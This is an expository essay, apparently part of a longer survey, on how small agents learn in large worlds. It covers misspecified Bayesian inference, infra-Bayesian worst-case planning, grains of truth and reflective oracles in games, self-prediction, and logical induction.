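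Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the rest of the grid can affect the agent's internal state only through the input cells, the agent faces a POMDP. The hidden state is the configuration of the whole grid, which can take countably infinitely many values. The agent has only finitely many internal configurations, however large it is, so there is always some behaviour it can't produce.

This result doesn't show how much memory the agent needs to act well. The alarm model produces infinitely many beliefs from only two hidden states, while an agent in an infinite grid may need almost no memory if its reward depends only on nearby cells. But if there are infinitely many states, the agent can't store even one number for each.

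They also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal, but only for an objective they call interactivity. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex in itself but predictable from its past. In practice they measure it as the prediction error of a frozen predictor minus that of a predictor that keeps learning. An agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by definition, so the result is largely built into the objective. If the objective is reward instead, the fixed counter in the tiger problem is already optimal without further learning.

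The experiments have no external environment. The agent sees only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and tries to keep its interactivity high. Networks with purely linear layers kept it high and did better with more layers, while standard nonlinear networks failed. This setup tests whether a learning method can keep adapting, but not how well an agent copes with a world too big to model.

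### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 0.3 or with probability 0.6. Each head favours 0.6 by 2 to 1, and each tail favours 0.3 by 1.75 to 1. A head and a tail together therefore favour 0.6 by 8 to 7. If the agent starts at even odds and sees 50 heads and 50 tails, its odds in favour of 0.6 are almost 800 to 1. As it sees more flips, it approaches certainty in a false hypothesis.

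*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains the general pattern. The log-odds between two hypotheses are a sum with one term per observation, so over $t$ observations they grow by about $t$ times the average term. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the hypotheses, this is

$t\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_2)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_1)\big]$.

In the coin example, the divergence from the truth is 0.020 nats for 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3, so the log-odds in favor of 0.6 grow by about 0.067 per toss. In 1966, Robert Berk proved more generally that, under suitable conditions, beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. These aren't always the numerically closest hypotheses. If the true probability of heads were 0.448, then 0.3 would be slightly nearer than 0.6, but the agent would still settle on 0.6.

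If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6. The log-odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, and this difference will eventually pass any limit in both directions. After 10,000 tosses, the agent has about a 91% chance of being more than 99% sure of one hypothesis, but it will still change its mind infinitely often as the tosses continue.

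Ties can also arise when several explanations fit the data perfectly. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) describes a worker with a disappointing career. One explanation is that she has no ability, in which case her circumstances don't matter. The other is that she has some ability but her circumstances exactly cancel it. The first explanation requires one quantity to take an exact value, and the second requires two. With $n$ observations, values within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the exact ones still fit. The prior probability of values in that range shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the first explanation and like $1/n$ for the second, so the odds in favour of the first grow like $\sqrt{n}$. Any smooth prior that gives positive weight everywhere therefore leads the worker to conclude that she has no ability, even though both explanations fit the data equally well.

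### The closest predictor and the best action

Suppose the agent with hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6 can buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. The price is 0.55.

| Belief in heads | Divergence from the truth | Decision | Profit the agent expects | Actual average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | Buy | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | Sell | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The agent settles on 0.6, the better predictor, and buys a ticket on every toss. This loses money, although acting on the worse predictor would make money. The losses don't change the agent's belief, because they contain no information beyond the tosses that convinced it. It chooses wrongly only when the price is between 0.5 and 0.6, and its mistake is always to buy. An agent that believed 0.3 would choose wrongly when the price is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the closer hypothesis is still the better guide over a wide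 range of prices.

Demski and Garrabrant note that even without realizability, a Bayesian agent's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis it considers by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. Here that bound is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for any sequence of tosses. But the hypothesis 0.6 itself has a log loss about 20 nats higher than the truth over 1,000 tosses, and the guarantee doesn't cover the agent's bets. The same limitation applies to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable environment. It predicts almost as well as any computable predictor even if its own environment isn't computable, but the known results about how well it acts all assume realizability.

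### Failing to settle on the closest hypothesis

The conclusion of Berk's theorem can fail when its conditions don't hold. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which beliefs don't concentrate near the closest hypothesis, even though the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses around it. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that beliefs do concentrate there in much larger models, under further conditions.

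Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal*, describe an ordinary statistical model that fails badly. Their agent predicts a number from up to 50 variables, only four of which matter, and assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. In fact, half the data points have no noise, and all their variables and outcomes are zero. The other half have twice the average noise variance. The hypothesis closest to the truth uses the right four variables and makes the best possible predictions. But as data accumulate, the agent shifts towards hypotheses with many more variables. Its predictions are poor, and it overestimates their accuracy.

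The noiseless points cause trouble even though they lie exactly on the line that the agent is looking for. Complicated hypotheses make nearly the same prediction at zero and different predictions elsewhere, so a mixture of them has little uncertainty at zero and more elsewhere. This pattern is much like the real noise, and no single hypothesis can produce it. The mixture therefore gives the data a higher probability than the closest hypothesis does, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to the hypotheses in it, even though their average prediction is worse.

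With finitely many variables, the agent eventually recovers, but it needs far more data with 100 candidate variables than with 50. If the noise really is constant, the extra variables do no harm. The evidence comes from simulations. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they picked the setting to cause trouble, and they leave open how often the problem occurs with real data.

Their remedy is to weaken each update by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1, which they choose by checking how well the resulting beliefs would have predicted past data. In one example, $\eta$ is about 0.4. With that value, a head in the coin example would favour 0.6 by 1.32 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The remedy helps an agent find its best hypothesis, but here it would only delay the agent's false certainty, because 0.6 would still be the closest hypothesis it has.

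### Actions that make the error worse

The agent's bets don't affect how the coin lands. When actions do affect what the agent observes, the closest hypothesis can depend on how often the agent takes each action. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses this case. Jin cites a 1991 result by Yaw Nyarko in which the agent switches between actions forever, because the data from each action favour a hypothesis that makes another action look better.

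In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018), Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack show how such feedback can give the error a direction. Their agent is certain that its ability is higher than it really is, and it tries to learn about an outside factor. Suppose a manager decides how much work to delegate to a team, and that average output is

$a + \varphi - (e-\varphi)^2$,

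where $a$ is the manager's ability, $\varphi$ is the quality of the team and $e$ is the amount delegated. The best choice is $e=\varphi$. (The manager considers only values of $\varphi$ for which a better team would mean more output.)

The manager overrates their own ability by 0.16 and starts by delegating the right amount. Output is lower than the manager expected, and since they never doubt their own ability, they conclude from the average output that the team's quality is 0.14 lower than it is. The manager therefore delegates less, which lowers output further and makes the team look even worse. If the manager keeps each level of delegation long enough to learn its average output, and relies only on the latest average, the error about the team grows from 0.14 to 0.18, then 0.19, and approaches 0.20. At that limit, the manager's forecast of output is exactly right, so more data at the same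 level of delegation can't reveal the mistake.

Lost output grows faster than overconfidence. Overrating ability by 0.16 eventually loses 0.04 of output, while overrating it by 0.24 loses 0.16. Underconfidence is less harmful because the feedback reduces the manager's error about the team instead of increasing it. A manager who underrates their own ability by 0.16 initially overrates the team by 0.20, but as their delegation changes, that error falls to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.02.

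An overconfident manager might stay overconfident even after admitting some doubt about their own ability. At the level of delegation they settle on, the true and false accounts predict the same average output. The manager would have to try other levels to tell the accounts apart, and has no reason to if the current level looks best.

### Planning for the worst case

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, a hypothesis need not describe the environment completely. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. The hypothesis is true if the set contains the real environment, so a small agent can hold a true hypothesis about a large world. For example, it can hold that every even-numbered coin toss lands heads and assume nothing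 about the other tosses. It can also spread probability over several such sets and learn which ones fit.

Suppose the agent's hypothesis is that the probability of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.7, but may vary from toss to toss by a rule too complicated for the agent to model. It can buy or sell the ticket from before, or do neither. At a price of 0.55, the worst case is an average loss of 0.15 whether it buys or sells, so it does neither and avoids the Bayesian agent's loss. At a price of 0.45, buying would earn 0.05 on average if the coin is fair, but the agent still refuses because it would lose 0.05 on average if the probability of heads were 0.4.

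In this example the agent refuses to trade at any price between 0.4 and 0.7. It can't lose money on average if its hypothesis is true, but it is biased towards doing nothing compared with an agent that knows the coin is fair. A wider set of probabilities is more likely to contain the true one but makes the agent more cautious. If the set includes every probability from 0 to 1, the agent never trades.

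Updating is also harder than it is for a Bayesian. An observation can change which distribution is worst, so an agent that updates each distribution separately may abandon a plan that was best when the plan was made. To avoid this, Kosoy and Appel's agent also keeps track of the reward it would have expected if the observation had been different.

### Agents that model each other

Realizability is harder to achieve if the environment contains other agents that are also learning. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each assumes that the other makes the same choice in every round. After one round, the second player plays the opposite of the first player's last move. The first player's hypotheses don't include that strategy. If we add it, the first player's best response is to alternate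 between heads and tails, which the second player's hypotheses don't include. If we add that too, the second player's best response changes again.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as the core of the grain-of-truth problem. A player's beliefs have a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the other player's actual strategy. To guarantee this, we need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the problem in 1993. They proved that in a repeated game, Bayesian players with a grain of truth learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, so neither could gain much by changing strategy alone.

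*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a known small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed step, or until someone defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, one of them is a best response. It is much harder to find a class with this property that contains every strategy a computer could follow. A player can't rely on running the other player's program, because that program may be running the player's own, and then the simulation never ends.

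### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoids this endless simulation. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" for programs including those that consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$.

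The random answers prevent paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed.

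With such an oracle, each player can estimate the other's choices without simulating them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this to build a class of environments that can contain other equally powerful Bayesian agents, so that each has a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. If the players don't know the game either, ordinary Bayesian planning may explore too little. A player can instead repeatedly draw one environment from its belief and act for a while as if it were the true one. If every player does this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

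These results are consistent with the earlier impossibility proofs because each proof relies on an assumption that doesn't hold here. John Nachbar's proof requires that for every random strategy in the class there is also a deterministic one that only makes choices the random one might make. The oracle's class contains random strategies without a matching deterministic one. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's proof adds a small random amount to each payoff, so that players are never exactly indifferent and have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues' class is countable, so it can't include arbitrary changes to the payoffs.

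The main drawback of reflective oracles is that no program can act as one. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate one, with guesses that eventually come as close as we like to the right answers. But the program can't determine how close its current guess is, so an agent with a deadline has no guarantee that the guess it acts on is accurate.

### Predicting one's own actions

Meulemans and colleagues go further and have the agent predict its own actions too. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent is therefore uncertain about its own behaviour, and its actions can be evidence about agents that resemble it.

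An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about a similar agent's choice may cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that considers the other's choice independent of its own gains exactly 1 by defecting, however likely the other is to cooperate. If the agent instead expects the other to make the same choice as it does with probability 0.9, its expected payoff is 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting, so it cooperates. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is rational, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

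To give such agents a grain of truth, they define a new oracle that answers questions about the agents' shared prediction model. This model covers universes whose programs can consult the same oracle, and they prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists. A reflective oracle also works, but it assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, and these outputs affect the predictions. The new oracle leaves such programs out. However, it requires all the agents to have the same prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

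Self-prediction can also trap an agent in bad behaviour. An agent in the alarm model might believe that it shuts the machine down only in universes where rewards are low from then on. It never shuts the machine down, so it never sees evidence against this belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, in any deterministic environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. Such beliefs can contain a grain of truth, which ensures accurate predictions only about what happens under the agent's actual behaviour. Random exploration can free the agent, but it can also lead it into irreversible harm.

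Both oracles make agents' predictions of each other consistent by giving every agent the same precomputed answers, which real agents don't have. Meulemans and colleagues think any practical version, such as a trained neural network, will probably lose the grain of truth. They leave open whether its performance would then degrade gradually or collapse.

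## When the agent cannot compute what its knowledge implies

A true model is of limited use to an agent that lacks the time to work out its consequences. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The definition of π already fixes the digit, so no observation can help, and the calculation is far too long to finish. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that Bayesian decision theory's only recommendation is to calculate the digit. Yet if nobody can predict such digits better than chance, taking the 0.6 seems clearly right.

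Here, the agent could store the answer in a single bit but can't compute it in time, whereas in the alarm model, beliefs are easy to compute but impossible to store exactly.

### Why coherent beliefs are out of reach

Probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything its knowledge implies. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it, and a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1+1=2. In general, coherent beliefs give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. The probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true must also equal the sum of their probabilities.

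A computer can calculate the 87,653rd digit quickly, but no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It follows that no program can compute coherent probabilities that equal 1 only for theorems. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while computing its probability ever more precisely, until we either found a proof or saw that the probability was below 1.

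Coherent beliefs may also give probability 1 to sentences that aren't theorems, so this argument doesn't cover every case. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) gives a proof that does. Suppose a program can compute coherent probabilities to any precision. We go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, building a collection whose members have a positive probability of all being true. At each step, we can add at least one of the new sentence and its negation while keeping that probability positive. We compute the probability for both options more and more precisely until one is clearly positive, then add that option. This procedure gives a program that generates a consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows is impossible.

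Extra memory doesn't remove this obstacle, because the proof holds however much memory the program uses. Mercier and colleagues also show that a program can produce guesses that converge to coherent probabilities. But at any moment we can't tell how far a guess is from its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless to finite reasoners. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows.

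### Sentences as bets

Garrabrant and colleagues allow an agent's beliefs to be incoherent at any given time, provided that nobody can use an efficient method to make unlimited money from its mistakes. The idea comes from Dutch book arguments, which defend probability theory by showing that an agent with incoherent beliefs will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. The traditional version is too demanding here, because a bookmaker can win by knowing a single logical fact that the agent doesn't.

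In logical induction, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences each day. On day $n$, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, which serves as the sentence's probability, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

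A trader is a program that places orders each day. It must compute its strategy for day $n$ in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Its orders can depend on the prices so far, including that day's, but a small change in a price must cause only a small change in an order.

Many bets stay open for a long time, some forever, so we need a way to value a trader's holdings while bets are still open. We calculate what the holdings would be worth under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is compatible, by simple propositional logic, with what the prover has established so far. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, and the prover then shows that at least one of A and B is true. The trader has spent $5 on shares worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment, even if the prover never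 establishes which sentence is true.

A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, over all days and all assignments not yet ruled out on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this criterion for any theorem prover. The program lists all polynomial-time traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their orders into those of one large trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true, so the large trader's total gain over all days is less than $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large one could too, because the other traders' losses are limited.

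Suitable prices exist because orders change smoothly with prices. If a trader buys a sentence at a low price and sells it at a high one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. (This also prevents paradoxes about sentences that refer to their own price, much as random answers do for a reflective oracle.)

### What follows from the criterion

The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60. Its gains would have no limit, although it would never risk more than 40 cents. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent.

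Market prices can also reflect patterns long before the prover confirms them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the prover can confirm this for each input only by running it. The price of "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" on day $n$ still approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however long the program takes. The sum of the prices of the three outputs also approaches 1, even if the market can't predict which one will occur.

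The market prices of unpredictable sentences approach the frequency with which those sentences are true. Let sentence $n$ be "the $2^n$-th decimal digit of π is a 7". (The $n$-th digit would be too easy, because a trader has time to calculate it by day $n$.) Suppose, as is commonly assumed, that no efficient method can pick out a subsequence of these sentences whose frequency of truth differs from 10%. Then the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ approaches 0.1 as $n$ grows.

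The market is also calibrated whenever the share of true sentences converges. If it prices infinitely many sentences in a sequence at about 0.8, and the share of these that are true converges, it must converge to about 0.8. But the share may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where one unpredictable digit determines whether all the sentences in a group are true or all are false. The right price is always 0.5, but each new group contains about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the share that are true keeps swinging above 90% and below 10%. A reasonable market can therefore have a very poor calibration record most of the time.

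A stronger theorem tests for bias within subsequences. Let $P_i$ be the price of sentence $i$ on day $i$, let $v_i$ be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and let the weights $w_i$, between 0 and 1, pick out part of the sequence. If an efficient method can compute the weights, which may depend smoothly on past and present prices, and their total is infinite, then the average error

$\dfrac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,(P_i-v_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}$

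comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. If it converges, it converges to zero.

### Underpricing every tenth sentence

Suppose that every tenth sentence in a sequence is true 60% of the time and the others 48.9% of the time, so half are true overall. Suppose also that no efficient method can predict them any better than this. A market that prices every sentence at 0.50 looks perfectly calibrated, since half of the sentences at that price are true. But if we set the weights to 1 for every tenth sentence and 0 for the rest, the average error is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, so the market fails the test.

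A trader can profit by buying shares in every tenth sentence. Each share gains 50 cents if the sentence is true and loses 50 cents if it is false, for an average gain of 0.6 × $0.50 − 0.4 × $0.50 = $0.10. But proofs may arrive slowly, so buying every share as it comes up could leave many bets open at once, and in the worst case they will all lose. To limit this risk, the trader waits for the prover to settle each bet before buying another share.

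If the outcomes behave like independent draws, the chance that its settled bets ever leave it $10 down is $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.03%. After 1,000 bets, it is $100 ahead on average. Its gains eventually exceed any limit while its losses stay bounded, so it exploits the market. In a market that meets the criterion, the price of every tenth sentence must therefore approach 0.60, and the price of the others must approach 0.489.

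In Garrabrant and colleagues' construction, the correction happens as other traders run out of money. While the price is 0.50, other traders must sell about as many shares as this one buys, or the large combined trader could make a substantial gain. The sellers lose 10 cents per share on average. When they reach their loss limits, the price must rise until the buyer stops buying.

### Errors that can last

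The traders' computing time determines which errors the market eventually removes. Suppose there are two kinds of sentences, one true 60% of the time and the other 40%, and it takes $2^n$ steps to find out which kind sentence $n$ is. If no polynomial-time trader can tell them apart, a price of 0.50 for all of them can last forever. An observer with enough computing time could predict the direction of the error, because the market always underprices the first kind and overprices the second. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could allow only traders whose computing time grows in proportion to $n$. This would make the market easier to run, but more patterns of error could survive.

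One bias remains however much time the traders have. Suppose the slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms aren't strong enough to prove this for all inputs at once. The market prices the claim for each input in turn at nearly 1. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is below 1, so the market permanently underprices the true general claim. No trader can exploit this, because the prover never proves or refutes the claim, so bets on it are never settled. A false general claim of this kind can't stay overpriced forever, because running the program on some input would eventually refute it and its price would fall to 0.

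### No deadline and no fixed machine

The criterion doesn't constrain what the agent believes on any particular day. A market that meets the criterion still meets it if we set every price on day 23 to zero. Meeting the criterion therefore doesn't show that an agent's present beliefs are unbiased.

Correcting an error can also take an extremely long time. In the example above, suppose the prover settles sentence $n$ only on day $2^n$. The trader buys sentence 10 on day 10 and waits until day 1,024. It then buys sentence 1,030 and waits until day $2^{1030}$, a number with 311 digits. Even if the prover settles every bet immediately, the construction guarantees only that a trader in position $k$ on the list, with a loss limit of $b$ dollars, can't gain more than $3\times2^{k+b}$ dollars. For $k=20$ and $b=10$, that still allows the trader to buy about 32 billion underpriced shares.

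No program can calculate, for every theorem and margin of error, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a price that is still too low after the deadline. One of the two searches would succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to a value below 1.

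The agent also needs more computation and memory each day, since it considers more traders and sentences. No fixed finite machine can meet the criterion for arithmetic. Such a machine has finitely many configurations, each with its own rule for computing prices. Since every price converges, every configuration that keeps recurring must give the limiting prices. Those prices would then be both coherent and computable, which Mercier and colleagues prove is impossible.

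### Is an unfinished calculation random?

Giving a digit of π a probability of 10% treats it as random, although it isn't. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises models of bounded rationality in which the agent assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. Satisfying the laws of probability itself takes computation, so we can't expect an agent with limited time to make estimates that obey them. The statistician I. J. Good discussed such estimates in 1977 and called them dynamic probabilities.

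Suppose two programs calculate the same distant digit by different methods, and the agent hasn't worked out that their outputs must match. If it treats the outputs as independent random digits, it gives a probability of 1% to both being 7, when 10% would be reasonable. If it then learns that the first output is 7, it still gives a probability of only 10% to the second being 7, although the second must be. This is the same mistake as forgetting that two machines share a switch, except that here the agent never worked out the connection.

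The objection is strong against any model in which an agent with limited time has fully coherent probabilities. It is weaker against logical induction, which allows prices to break the laws of probability at any finite time. If an efficient method can list many such pairs of programs, and each pair provably agrees, the prices of matching outputs eventually become nearly equal. A price of 0.1 can then mean only that no efficient trader can keep profiting from such prices, without implying that the digit is random. This justifies the agent's prices over a long sequence, but gives little support to its price for one digit on one day.

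### Testing decisions instead of beliefs

Logical induction doesn't cover how an agent should act or which calculations are worth its time. Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar test to decisions. Their agent faces a long series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It can consult hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. None of them has to be a true model of the environment.

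First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If $e_t$ is its estimate and $r_t$ its reward, the average of $e_t-r_t$ must approach zero or stay below it. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

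Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can take either a certain payoff $x_t$ or the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payoff and promises $x_t$. Since the payoff always matches the promise, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis earns 0.50 on average in its tests, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for any other promise below 0.50. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn on average at least the larger of 0.50 and $x_t$. In the long run, it therefore takes the digit in almost every round where $x_t$ is below 0.50 and the certain payoff in almost every round where $x_t$ is above 0.50.

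The test for estimates allows an agent to underestimate its rewards forever, as long as every hypothesis that keeps predicting higher rewards fails its tests. It doesn't allow lasting overestimates, because an agent that overrated its current choices could ignore better advice. As in the tiger problem, estimates that are too low needn't lead to worse decisions.

Agents with limited computing power can meet this standard, but it too applies only in the long run. The agent may choose badly for any finite number of rounds, and it learns to maximise only the reward of the current choice, not the effect on later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem.
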